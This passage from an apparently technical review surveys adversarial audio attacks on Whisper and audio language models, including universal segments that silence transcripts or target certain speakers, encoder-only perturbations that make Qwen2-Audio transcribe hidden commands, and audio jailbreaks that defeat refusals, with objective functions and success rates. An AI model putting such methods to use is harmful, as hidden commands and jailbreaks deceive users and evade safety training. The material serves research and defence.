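Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 barely affected Whisper small, but Whisper is still vulnerable to other attacks. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters speech features and then resynthesises the voice, instead of adding noise to the waveform. Whisper large had a word error rate of 53% on recordings made this way to attack Whisper small.

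### Whether people can hear it

Researchers often call their perturbations imperceptible because no sample changes by more than a small limit. Attacks on Whisper commonly use a limit of 0.02, on a scale where the largest possible amplitude is 1. If speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 and the attacker changes every sample by the full 0.02, the amplitude ratio is 5, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 × log₁₀ 5, or 14 decibels. If the speech has half that amplitude, the signal-to-noise ratio is only 8 decibels.

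Noise 14 decibels below the signal can be clearly audible. *SirenAttack* (2019) cites a music-industry guideline that noise must be at least 20 decibels below the signal to go unnoticed. That guideline is rough because a signal-to-noise ratio measures a perturbation's total energy relative to the signal, but not its pitch or timing.

Whether a listener hears a perturbation depends on its frequency and on the speech playing at the same time. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. A faint hiss can be inaudible during an "s", which has most of its energy at high frequencies, but noticeable during a low vowel or a pause. Two perturbations with the same peak amplitude can therefore sound very different, and a limit on peak amplitude can allow small changes that listeners hear while ruling out larger ones that speech would mask.

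Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, replaced the sample limit with a model of masking. For each moment and frequency band *k*, they estimated the threshold *θ*(*k*) below which the speech hides other sounds. They first found a small perturbation that worked, then removed the sample limit and minimised

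loss for the wanted sentence + *α* × average of max(*p*(*k*) − *θ*(*k*), 0)

where *p*(*k*) is the level of the perturbation and *α* sets the importance of staying hidden. The second term is zero wherever the perturbation is below the threshold, so the search can use as much energy there as it likes. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 test recordings against Lingvo, a recogniser from Google.

In a listening test, people heard background noise in 19% of the original clips, 66% of the clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method and 23% of those made with masking. The difference between 19% and 23% could be due to chance. But when listeners compared a masked clip with its original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the masked perturbations were somewhat audible, but someone who hears only the altered clip has little reason to suspect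 it.

A smaller test was less favourable to masking. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated 82% of the original clips as clean, but only 36% of the clips with masked perturbations and 14% of those with ordinary perturbations. They could still write down what the speaker said and almost never heard any of the attacker's words, which is enough for many attacks. People tolerate hiss on a recording, and an attacker can also shape a perturbation to resemble reverberation, which listeners expect in a room.

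### One sound for every recording

With a linear score, the worst perturbation depends only on the weights, so the same one works on every recording. In a deep network, the gradient varies between recordings. Carlini and Wagner left open whether a universal perturbation, a single one that works on many recordings, existed for speech.

Multilingual versions of Whisper first identify the language and then transcribe. Olivier and Raj used 70 sentences in seven languages to compute a single 30-second perturbation to make Whisper identify any speech as Serbian. At about 40 decibels, the perturbation raised the medium model's word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language they tested.

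*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a shorter and more effective attack. If the first token from Whisper's decoder is the end-of-text token, the transcript is empty, so the attacker has to control only that token instead of every word in a sentence.

The team placed a segment of 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, in front of the speech, with a sample limit of 0.02. They looked for the segment *a* that maximised

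Σ log P(first token = end of text | *a* followed by *x*)

summed over the recordings *x* in a training set. The result acts as a spoken version of the end-of-text token. They computed a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested it on recordings that they had not used to compute it. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty. A random segment of the same kind had no effect.

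The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium model, the recordings it failed to silence averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the rest, and the segment still cut their transcripts to 25 words. The attack also silenced at least 92% of clips from talks, television programmes and volunteers' recordings. But when the medium model translated French into English instead of transcribing, the same segment silenced only 10.5% of the recordings.

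Raina and colleagues call the segment imperceptible because it is short and, on a spectrogram, weaker than typical speech. They also note that it probably sounds like static. Since it plays before anyone talks, speech can do little to mask it. A listener in a quiet room might well notice a short burst of hiss, but would have no obvious reason to connect it with a missing transcript.

Wong and Shen (2025) found in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* that the segment can be quieter, at least for small models. It remained effective on the English-only tiny and small versions with a sample limit of about 0.005, which is 12 decibels lower. At that limit, they could also shorten it to about 0.4 seconds.

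They then tried an easier goal, partial suppression, which rewards the end-of-text token anywhere among the first few tokens instead of only in first place. They suggest that this allows an even lower limit, about 0.00125, but the evidence is weak. With a limit of 0.005, partial suppression emptied 97.9% of the tiny model's transcripts, compared with 80.4% for the original goal. On the small model it emptied 22.5%, compared with 94.8%, and Wong and Shen report that the search for this model was still improving when it ended. Their main comparison also includes a result that looks impossible, with 99.5% of transcripts empty but an average length of 123 words, so two entries may have been swapped.

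A universal segment can also change which task a model performs. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used one to make Whisper medium translate French speech into English when it was set to transcribe. The output for each recording was almost always entirely in English or entirely in French.

With the same length and limit as the muting segment, about 43% of the output was English. Raising the limit to 0.2 increased this to 62%. The strongest version reached 98%, but it lasted 5.12 seconds and had a limit of 2.0. That is twice the largest value a normal audio file can hold, so the limit had no practical effect and the segment could be louder than the speech.

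### Silencing some speakers and not others

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended the muting attack to audio language models. Its main target, Qwen2-Audio, has no Whisper decoder, so the segment has to make the language model end its answer before the first word.

Silencing the model took a longer sound. A 0.64-second segment silenced none of the recordings, although it raised the word error rate from 6.6% to 22.1%. At 1.6 seconds, 95.5% of the answers were empty, and at 3.2 seconds all of them were. The longer segment also worked under other instructions. The team computed it with the model set to transcribe, but it also silenced 97% of answers about the speaker's gender.

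IBM's Granite-Speech was harder to silence. With 3.2 seconds of noise, 98.5% of its answers were empty when it chose the most likely token each time. When it compared several possible answers before choosing one, the figure fell to 46%, partly because the settings favoured longer answers.

Ma and colleagues then computed segments that make Qwen2-Audio return an empty answer for only one group of speakers. During the search, they rewarded an empty answer for the chosen group and a normal transcript for everyone else. The same segment is placed before every recording, but its effect depends on the speaker's voice. The last column gives word error rates (character error rates for Chinese) for the group that the attack should not affect.

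| Group to silence | Group to leave alone | Silenced in first group, % | Error rate in second group, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 92.2 | 5.9 → 19.4 |
| Men | Women | 71.2 | 4.5 → 6.6 |
| English speech | French speech | 85.4 | 10.3 → 12.6 |
| French speech | English speech | 62.1 | 5.6 → 19.0 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85.4 | 9.9 → 10.3 |
| Chinese speech | English speech | 92.6 | 5.6 → 14.9 |

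The segment meant for women also silenced 14.7% of the recordings of men, and most of the segments noticeably damaged transcripts in the group they weren't meant for. Even so, a company would struggle to detect an attack like this, because its service would keep working for many users.

The attack depends on information that the encoder keeps. Without any attack, Qwen2-Audio correctly named the speaker's gender in 92.7% of the recordings when asked. With the segment meant for women, transcripts tended to be shorter when the model was more confident that the speaker was a woman. This version of the attack would fail if the encoder discarded information about the speaker's voice, but the model could then no longer answer ordinary questions about who is speaking. The encoder can't discard information about the language, because the model needs it to transcribe the speech.

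Ma and colleagues needed the weights of the whole model, including the language model, to compute these segments. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal perturbation computed on the encoder alone.

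## Attacks that use only the encoder

An attacker who has a product's encoder but not its language model can run a recording of somebody saying "unlock the door" through the encoder, then search for a perturbation that gives a different recording almost the same representation. If the match is close enough, the language model should respond as if somebody had spoken the command. The attacker can't directly calculate a perturbation that makes the model output "unlock the door", because that calculation starts from the model's text probabilities.

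Attacks that use only the encoder come from work on images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Sabour and colleagues altered a picture slightly until a network's hidden layers responded to it much as they did to a different picture. *Defending Your Voice* (2020) applied a related method to sound, altering recordings so that the speaker encoder in voice-conversion software produced the wrong voice vector. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) used only a vision encoder to make innocent-looking images that caused a language model to produce harmful text, without access to that model's weights.

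### The single-channel argument

The case for expecting such attacks to work on audio language models has three premises:

1. The language model receives sound only through the encoder.
2. A small change to a recording can bring the encoder's output close to its output for another utterance.
3. Similar encoder outputs produce similar behaviour.

If all three hold, safety training may give no protection, because developers mostly apply it to the language model, which receives vectors that resemble those of ordinary speech.

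An exact match would make the third premise unnecessary. The model's reply is *L*(*A*(Φ(*x*)), *p*), where Φ is the encoder, *A* the adapter, *L* the language model and *p* the text prompt. If *z* is the recording of the command and Φ(*x* + *δ*) = Φ(*z*), the model treats *x* + *δ* and *z* identically whatever *A*, *L* and *p* are, so no training of the language model could teach it to distinguish them. Real attacks achieve only an approximate match, so their success depends on how close the match is and on how the language model handles the remaining difference.

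### Is the encoder the only route?

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak on Qwen2-Audio, which has a single encoder. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Removing one frequency band from the perturbation usually stopped the attack. They then took the vectors that the adapter had produced for the intact attack and inserted them into the run with the damaged attack. The jailbreak worked again in 10 of 12 cases.

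Inserting the vectors deeper in the language model undid fewer attacks, four of the 12 at layer 12 and none from layer 18 onwards, probably because other positions had already used the damaged ones. If the first premise is right, inserting them at the adapter should undo all 12. Sound reaches Qwen2-Audio's language model only through the adapter, so the two failures there probably come from details of the procedure. The team computed the perturbation using the whole model, so the experiment supports the first premise but doesn't show that an attacker could succeed using only the encoder.

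Hybrid models such as HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni and Kimi-Audio give the language model both continuous vectors and discrete tokens. If an attacker matches only the vectors, the tokens may still carry the original speech. This makes the attack harder but not impossible, since an attacker who has the networks that produce both inputs can search for a perturbation that works on both.

A video encoder is less useful as a second way to check what was said. For example, a camera pointed at a front door can't show whether a voice said "lock" or "unlock".

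### How close does the match have to be?

A small perturbation usually can't remove every trace of the original speech. This is even harder for a universal perturbation, which has to turn thousands of different recordings into the same encoder output. The language model then receives an encoding somewhere between those of the original and target utterances, and the words around a damaged stretch may help it recover the original.

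Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 barely affected Whisper small. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because Whisper's decoder can use surrounding words to override a corrupted sound, and its encoder can draw on the clean audio on both sides of the three-second perturbation. They did not test this explanation separately. The decoder's use of context could also help an attacker. If a recording only partly matches the attacker's target command, and sounds like either "unlock the door" or a string of fragments, a language model may well interpret it as the complete sentence.

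The third premise has a similar problem. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which concerns vision-language models, points out that a perturbation's effect on the encoder's output must also pass through the adapter and the language model to alter the answer. A high cosine similarity to the target doesn't guarantee this because, as with the fan and the cough, the direction of the remaining difference matters as well as its size.

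The encoder produces different vectors when two people say "unlock the door", but a useful assistant has to respond to both in the same way. An attacker's audio therefore only needs to produce vectors within the range that the language model treats as that sentence, which may be much easier than matching the vectors of one recording exactly.

If the encoder's output for the attack does not exactly match its output for the openly spoken command, the language model's internal activity can also differ. Any such difference must come from the encoder's output, because identical outputs would produce identical activity. *SPIRIT* (2025) proposes that attacks act mainly through a subset of neurons that are highly sensitive to noise, and looks for them by measuring how much each neuron's activity changes under a perturbation. Differences in internal activity may not help much with detection, since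 Chen and colleagues found that a classifier using the input detected their attack as well as one using the language model's internal vectors.

### Hiding a command or overcoming a refusal

Even a perfect match to a spoken command only makes the model respond as it would to that command, which it may refuse. The argument about safety training doesn't account for this limit.

Chen and colleagues had a synthetic voice read 520 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio, and the model complied with 0.8% of them. A perturbation that perfectly imitated those recordings would therefore succeed 0.8% of the time. The jailbreak they studied succeeded 76.7% of the time, because its search uses the whole model to find sounds that lead to compliance. LLaMA-Omni, another audio language model, complied with 41% of the requests without any perturbation, so imitation alone would often work on that model.

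An attacker who has only the encoder might get around a refusal by splitting the request. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, the image carries the harmful part and the text prompt is generic. Without splitting, encoder-only attacks suit commands that a model would obey from anyone. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to transfer money to a numbered account, which is harmless as text but not when a banking agent can act on it. The attack hides the command from the people in the room, while the language model receives it clearly.

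### One perturbation for each sentence

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper tested the method on Qwen2-Audio in December 2025, in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. They chose three target sentences and synthesised one recording of each. For each sentence they then searched for a single perturbation that would work on any speech, with no sample changing by more than 0.02. The search minimised

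(1/*N*) Σₜ [1 − cos(Φₜ(*x* + *δ*), Φₜ(*z*))]

averaged over many recordings *x*. Here Φₜ is the encoder's vector at position *t*, *z* is the recording of the target sentence and *N* is the number of positions. The quantity in square brackets is the drift between the two vectors at one position, so the search looks for the lowest average drift from the target.

Ziv and colleagues compared the sequences by computing cosine similarity at each position. This gives every position the same weight, whereas positions with large vectors would dominate a single cosine computed over the whole sequence. The score is high when the right sounds occur in the right order. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that the representations were identical.

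Equal weighting makes the average drift less informative for short sentences. "Unlock the door" takes about a second, or 50 of the 1,500 positions in Whisper's 30-second window. If the target recording is padded to the full window, the words make up about 3% of the average. A perturbation could match the padding exactly, have a drift of 1 across the words, and still have an average drift of only 0.03. A low average is therefore weak evidence that an attack succeeded, and the model's output is a better test.

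Ziv and colleagues computed the perturbations on clearly read English and tested them on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with US, British and Australian accents | 78.1 | 97.7 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Harder read speech | 79.4 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
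| One-second keywords | 61.0 | 85.5 | 93.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 72.8 | 92.6 | 91.5 | 0.0 |

Ziv and colleagues suggest that "Hey Qwen" did worst on the keywords partly because one second leaves little room for the perturbation. But the longest sentence had its best result on the same one-second clips, so duration alone can't explain the difference. "Qwen" is also an unusual word. They counted spellings such as "Quinn" as correct, but the model may have written other similar-sounding words that they didn't count.

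The random-noise control used five different noises with the same limit of 0.02, and none produced a target sentence. This shows that Qwen2-Audio doesn't write "unlock the door" whenever there is hiss. But random noise would hardly ever produce one particular sentence, so the test is easy to pass. The noise may also have been quieter than the perturbations. Values spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02 have a root-mean-square amplitude of about 0.012, and a perturbation that used the full limit at every sample would be 4.8 decibels louder.

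A recording of the target sentence, scaled to the same limit and mixed into the speech, would have been a stronger control. It would have shown how much the search adds beyond playing the command quietly in the background.

### A transcript is not an action

Ziv and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's transcript exactly matched the target sentence, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation, spacing and the alternative spellings of "Qwen". This is a strict test of control over the words, because a transcript that contained the target sentence and some of the original speech would count as a failure.

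The experiment doesn't show that a voice assistant would carry out the command. An assistant that controls a lock would also have to treat the words as an instruction from its user and choose the right function, and the audio would have to pass any check of the speaker's identity. The experiment included none of these steps.

The gap is widest for "I will delete your data", which Ziv and colleagues describe as a test of manipulating the assistant. When Qwen2-Audio transcribes that sentence, its output records that somebody said it. Under the third premise, an assistant that received the perturbed recording in conversation would respond as if the user had made the threat, and would probably ask what the user meant.

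They also conclude that safety mechanisms at or after the language model are insufficient against this kind of attacker. That is plausible for commands a model would obey from anyone. But the results only show how well the attack controls Qwen2-Audio's transcripts. They don't test its safety training, because a safe model has no reason to refuse to transcribe any of the three sentences.

Ziv and colleagues compare the encoder-only attack with a whole-model attack only on time and memory, not on success rate. For 1,000 steps, the encoder-only search took 2 minutes and 2 seconds and used 7.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the whole-model search took 7 minutes and 28 seconds and used 15.5 gigabytes. All their results come from one model, so they don't show that other products with a Whisper encoder are vulnerable to the same perturbations.

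### Where the perturbation goes

Roh and colleagues misdescribe the attack by Ziv and colleagues in the paper that introduces CodecAttack, a method designed to survive audio compression. They write that Ziv and colleagues perturb the encoder's internal representations, which would require an attacker who can modify the deployed model while it is running.

In the original paper, *δ* is a list of changes to the waveform's samples, and the encoder stays fixed. The attacker uses the encoder's vectors only on their own computer, to work out which changes to make. The paper calls its method a "latent-space" attack, which is easy to misread as changing the encoder's vectors directly, because "latent space" usually refers to vectors inside a network.

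The difference affects both the access an attacker needs and whether the attack survives compression. An attacker can send a modified waveform to a bank's voice agent just by phoning the bank, but would have to break into the bank's system to edit the vectors inside the agent. Roh and colleagues reason that the attack trivially survives compression because the perturbation is added after the audio has been decoded. A change to the waveform is compressed with the rest of the recording and may not survive.

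### Six ways to mislead an audio-video model

Ziv and colleagues moved the encoder's output towards a chosen target. An attacker who only wants wrong answers can instead move it away from the original output. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with five others on models that process sound, video and text, changing only the sound. Their encoder objective follows *VEAttack* (2025), which attacks vision-language models through the vision encoder alone.

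The version published at the ACL 2026 conference covers four models and adds simulated room acoustics. The preprint covers three models and gives detailed results for VideoLLaMA2, whose encoder, BEATs, is unrelated to Whisper. For each objective, Hussain and colleagues computed one 10-second perturbation and repeated it for the length of the recording.

The perturbations in the table were computed on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. Music-AVQA requires short answers about musical performances, and AVSD requires a description of a video. The middle columns give the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong. The last column gives a signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, that ignores differences in overall volume.

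| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the right answer less likely | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 | −11.48 |
| Move the encoder's output | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 | −1.77 |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 | −1.02 |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 | 0.33 |
| Randomise attention | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 | 0.05 |
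| Move the language model's internal vectors | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 | 0.56 |
| All six together | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 | −6.23 |

On AVQA, the encoder objective cut VideoLLaMA2's accuracy from 95.6% to 11.0%, although the video was intact. Many of the questions require both sound and picture, so the video often couldn't make up for the damaged sound. The model's average confidence in its answer fell only from 0.93 on clean recordings to 0.80 when the attack succeeded.

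The attack raised VideoLLaMA2's average attention score for sound from 9.0 to 13.6. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the score barely changed, from 13.01 to 13.03, so a higher score may not be a useful sign of the attack in other models.

The high figures in the AVSD column are weaker evidence than they appear. A language model judged those descriptions, and even the weakest objective changed 41.5% of them from correct to incorrect. Any loud added sound might account for much of the 57% that the encoder objective achieved.

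### How weak a point is the encoder?

Hussain and colleagues call the encoder a critical vulnerability bottleneck. The AVQA results support this in one respect, because no other single objective came close to 89% under the same training schedule. Loudness doesn't explain the gap, since the perturbation that made the right answer less likely was almost 10 decibels louder and flipped only about a tenth of the answers.

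But the lead reflects how quickly the search finds a harmful sound as well as how harmful the sound can be. In a longer run, with 500,000 steps instead of 300,000 and five times as many examples, the objective that had scored 10.27% reached 93.15%. An attacker with the whole model can always do at least as well as one with only the encoder, since they can use the same perturbation. Using only the encoder lets an attacker find a harmful sound with less computation, because the search doesn't have to run through billions of further parameters.

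Hussain and colleagues measured similarity after the adapter, so their attacker needs the adapter's weights as well as the encoder's. Many encoders are public, but the adapter belongs to the individual product. Ziv and colleagues used only the encoder's output, so their experiment is the closer test of a grey-box attacker.

The added sound is stronger than the original recording, with a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.77 decibels. The limits on each sample ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, and even the lowest is 15 times the limit that Ziv and colleagues used. Hussain and colleagues nevertheless describe the distortion as low, partly because of a measure that uses an image-recognition network to compare pictures of the spectrograms. A listener would certainly hear the added sound, but might take it for a natural one because the search started from a recording of ringing bells.

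### Transfer to other sounds and other encoders

Musical recordings are also vulnerable to the attack, despite the drop from 89.12% on AVQA to 12.92% on Music-AVQA. When Hussain and colleagues computed a new perturbation on Music-AVQA, the encoder objective reached 89.07% there. The new perturbation flipped only 2.30% of answers on AVQA and 24.55% on AVSD.

VideoLLaMA2's encoder is easy to disrupt on either kind of material, but each perturbation works mainly on audio similar to the audio used to compute it. This is an obstacle for an attacker who doesn't know what audio the model will receive. It matters less to an attacker who can expect a certain kind of input, such as one targeting a service that labels music.

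Transfer between models is harder to judge. Hussain and colleagues find it limited in both versions of the paper. In the preprint's comparison of models, which uses the objective that makes the right answer less likely, a perturbation made for VideoLLaMA2 flipped 10.27% of answers on that model, 4.61% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.62% on Qwen3-Omni. Perturbations made for the two Qwen models flipped only 5.10% and 4.40% of answers on the models they were made for, so they can't show much about transfer.

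For the encoder objective, the preprint reports the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed vectors, where lower values mean more drift. The perturbation made for VideoLLaMA2 reduced the similarity to 0.50 on that model's encoder and to 0.62 on PANN, an unrelated network that labels sounds. For Qwen3-Omni's encoder, the text gives 0.70, but the layout of the table implies 0.96. It isn't clear how much of the drift on the other encoders comes from the design of the perturbation, because there is no comparison with ordinary noise of the same loudness.

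The preprint also reports that perturbations made specifically for the Qwen encoders lowered the similarity to 0.74 for Qwen2.5-Omni but only to 0.93 for Qwen3-Omni. The evidence that the encoder is the weak point therefore comes mainly from VideoLLaMA2. Qwen3-Omni's encoder may be more robust, or its vectors may all point in similar directions, in which case a small change in direction could still do harm.

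Whisper is an exception to the limited transfer. The perturbation produced for VideoLLaMA2 with the encoder objective raised Whisper large-v2's word error rate on read English by 96 percentage points. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to loudness, but their figures don't fit that explanation well. The perturbation produced with all six objectives was over 4 decibels louder than the encoder one but raised the rate by only 49 points. The one that reduced attention to the video was less than 1 decibel quieter than the encoder one but raised the rate by only 10. A sound designed to displace BEATs' vectors apparently has some property that also disrupts Whisper.

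## Continuous features and discrete tokens

Luo, Zhou and colleagues suggested in their survey that continuous features give attackers more ways to attack a model than discrete tokens do. With tokens, a shift in the encoder's vectors reaches the language model only if it changes a token. Whether tokens are safer therefore depends on how often a small shift changes a token, and on who chooses the shift.

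### What rounding does to a shift

Most tokenisers use vector quantisation. They compare each encoder vector *e* with the vectors in a fixed codebook, *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, and output the index of the nearest one.

Suppose each vector has only one number and the codebook has entries at 0 and 1, so the boundary between the two tokens lies at 0.5. A shift from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the token, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 1. A shift from 0.1 to 0.3 is ten times as large but leaves the token the same. Quantisation therefore absorbs some noise and amplifies other noise, depending on how close the vector was to a boundary.

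The same holds for longer vectors. If *a* is the nearest entry and *b* is another, the shortest shift that brings *e* to the boundary between them has length

(‖*e* − *b*‖² − ‖*e* − *a*‖²) / (2‖*a* − *b*‖)

In the example, a feature at 0.49 has to move 0.01 to reach the boundary, and one at 0.1 has to move 0.4. Only movement towards *b* brings the feature closer to the boundary, so a shift aimed at the boundary can be much smaller than a random one and still cross it. Random shifts still change tokens, because a large codebook has boundaries on many sides of each vector.

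A finer codebook makes token changes more frequent but smaller. If features are spread evenly along a line, with a codebook entry at every whole number, raising them all by 0.02 changes 2% of the tokens, each to an entry 1 away. With entries 0.1 apart, the same shift changes 20% of the tokens, each to an entry 0.1 away. The average change is 0.02 in both cases. A language model doesn't receive these distances, though. It looks up each token number in its own table of learned vectors, where neighbouring codebook entries may or may not have similar vectors.

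### Counting changed tokens

Unit edit distance measures how much a disturbance changes a token sequence. *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling* (Gat, Kreuk and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divided by the sequence's length. The method first removes repeated tokens so that slower speech doesn't count as a difference. If a clean recording gives 7 7 7 3 3 9 and a noisy copy gives 7 7 5 3 3 9, the shortened sequences are 7 3 9 and 7 5 3 9. They differ by one insertion, so the distance is one divided by the six original positions, or about 17%.

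Gat and colleagues turned HuBERT's vectors into tokens with codebooks of different sizes and added background noise to the audio at 5 to 15 decibels. The distance between the token sequences for clean and noisy audio rose from 29.7% with a 50-entry codebook to 36.5% with a 500-entry one. The distance also rose with codebook size when the researchers changed the tempo, pitch or room acoustics.

A low distance isn't enough to make a tokeniser good. Gat and colleagues point out that a tokeniser assigning every sound the same token would have a distance of zero but be useless.

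### Five branches and a vote

In *StableToken*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make tokens steadier without shrinking the codebook. Their tokeniser starts from Whisper large-v3 and quantises the vectors halfway through the encoder. Five branches each multiply the same vector by their own weights to get 13 numbers, then keep only the signs. The 13 signs make 13 bits, enough for 8,192 tokens. Each bit works like the one-number example, with its boundary at zero.

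The branches then vote on each bit separately. The table shows one position from a noisy recording where the correct token is 3485. The branches differed on only two bits.

| Source | Token | Bit worth 128 | Bit worth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 3485 | 1 | 0 |
| Branch 2 | 3517 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch 3 | 3517 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch 4 | 3485 | 1 | 0 |
| Branch 5 | 3357 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of the vote | 3485 | 1 | 0 |

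Three of the five branches chose the wrong token, and a vote on whole tokens would have tied between 3485 and 3517. Voting on each bit separately recovers the correct token because the errors are in different bits. This fails if noise flips the same bit in three branches.

During training, three branches receive the clean recording and two receive a noisy copy. A penalty pulls the branches together before they take the signs:

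(1/5) Σᵢ ‖*p*ᵢ − *p̄*‖²

Here *p*ᵢ is the list of 13 numbers from branch *i* and *p̄* is the average over all five.

Song and colleagues tested StableToken with three kinds of synthetic noise, reduced sample precision, and two sets of recorded sounds. The disturbances were mild, with white noise at 25 decibels and recorded sounds at 16. StableToken's unit edit distance averaged 10.17%. The best earlier tokeniser trained on transcripts, the S³ tokeniser from the speech synthesiser CosyVoice, averaged 26.17%. R-Spin, which builds on self-supervised learning and was designed to resist noise, averaged 16.48%. StableToken had trained on most of these disturbances at similar levels, but it did almost as well, at 10.96%, on recorded sounds it had not trained on.

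The vote contributes less than the training. A single branch averaged 25.4% over the six conditions. Using five branches with ordinary training lowered this to 22.5%, adding noisy copies lowered it to 18.4%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 10.2%. The penalty works by comparing several branches, so the effects of the vote and the training can't be separated completely.

### Whether the language model benefits

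The gain carries over to speech language models. Song and colleagues connected several tokenisers to the same language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained each combination on the same tasks. The resulting models transcribed clean speech about equally well. When held-out recorded sounds were added at the same loudness as the speech, the word error rate was 20.3% with StableToken and 29.9% with the baseline. On CHiME-4, which includes real recordings from noisy places, the rate was 35.9% with StableToken and 51.1% with the next best tokeniser. Emotion recognition also declined more slowly with StableToken as noise increased.

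An error rate of 35.9% is still high, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steadier tokens. Song and colleagues used the other tokenisers as released, so training data and design differed too. They also had no version of the language model that took continuous features, so the results show that some tokens are better than others in noise, but not that tokens are better than continuous features.

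Facto, a later tokeniser, supports part of the case for steadiness. It estimates which part of each WavLM vector comes from the speaker and the recording conditions, and removes that part before assigning tokens (Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues, 2026, *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*). Under the disturbances Song and colleagues used, its unit edit distance was about half that of the tokenisers it was compared with, which did not include StableToken.

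Facto's tokens made text-to-speech more accurate, because steadier tokens are easier to predict from text. At 12.5 tokens a second, the synthesised speech had a word error rate of 2.7%, compared with 3.6% for FocalCodec and 4.5% for Kanade, two competing tokenisers. But a language model trained on Facto's tokens was no better at distinguishing real words from invented ones, with 61.0% correct compared with 61.6% for Kanade, so steadier tokens don't necessarily carry more of the language's structure.

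### Codecs in noise

Codecs usually quantise in several stages. The first codebook gives a rough approximation, and each later one approximates the remaining error. The bitrate is the number of frames per second, times the number of stages, times the base-2 logarithm of the codebook size. EnCodec has 75 frames a second and 1,024 entries per codebook, so each stage adds 750 bits a second.

With several stages, the tokens can change without changing the sound. If we add a second codebook with entries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 to the one-number example, a feature at 0.49 becomes 0, and the remainder of 0.49 becomes 0.5. A feature at 0.51 becomes 1, and the remainder of −0.49 becomes −0.5. The two features get different tokens at both stages, but each pair of entries adds up to 0.5. This may be one reason why the unit edit distance of a codec called SpeechTokenizer rose from 26.7% with one stage to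 62.1% with eight in tests by Song and colleagues, although the extra stages made the rebuilt speech more accurate.

Tseng and Harwath (*Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, 2025) measured the rebuilt sound instead of the tokens. They added everyday background noise, white noise or reverberation to clean speech, passed it through five codecs and tested how well other models could recognise the words, the speaker and the emotion. They compared each result with the same noisy recording before compression, which isolates the damage done by the codec.

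The codec DAC, at its highest bitrate, lost the least across the three disturbances, followed closely by EnCodec and FreqCodec. SpeechTokenizer and HiFi-Codec did much worse, although they run at only 4,000 and 3,000 bits per second, while DAC and EnCodec can use up to 24,000. Even DAC lost additional words in heavy background noise and additional information about speaker and emotion in echoing rooms.

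At 3,000 bits a second, EnCodec did better than DAC under most conditions. Robustness at a high bitrate therefore doesn't predict robustness at a low one. This matters because language models often use tokens with far lower bitrates, such as 325 bits a second in StableToken and at most 480 in Apertus 1.5. HiFi-Codec also did worse than EnCodec at a similar bitrate. Tseng and Harwath suggest that training data may be one cause, since HiFi-Codec was trained only on speech, while EnCodec was also trained on music and other sounds.

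They offer a partial explanation based on additivity. A codec *f* is additive if *f*(*X* + *Y*) = *f*(*X*) + *f*(*Y*), so its output for noisy speech is the sum of its outputs for the speech and the noise. Rounding violates this because two features of 0.3 each become 0, but their sum of 0.6 becomes 1. Higher bitrates generally made the codecs more additive, and the more additive codecs tended to cope better with noise. With only five codecs, though, this correlation doesn't prove that additivity was the cause.

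### The blocked gradient

Tokens seem to offer one clear advantage against an attacker, because rounding removes the slope that the attacker would use. If a feature is rounded to the nearest whole number, a tiny increase at 0.1 doesn't change the token, so the slope is zero. At 0.5 the token jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope is undefined. An attacker who works backwards from the model's answer therefore learns nothing about how to adjust the sound.

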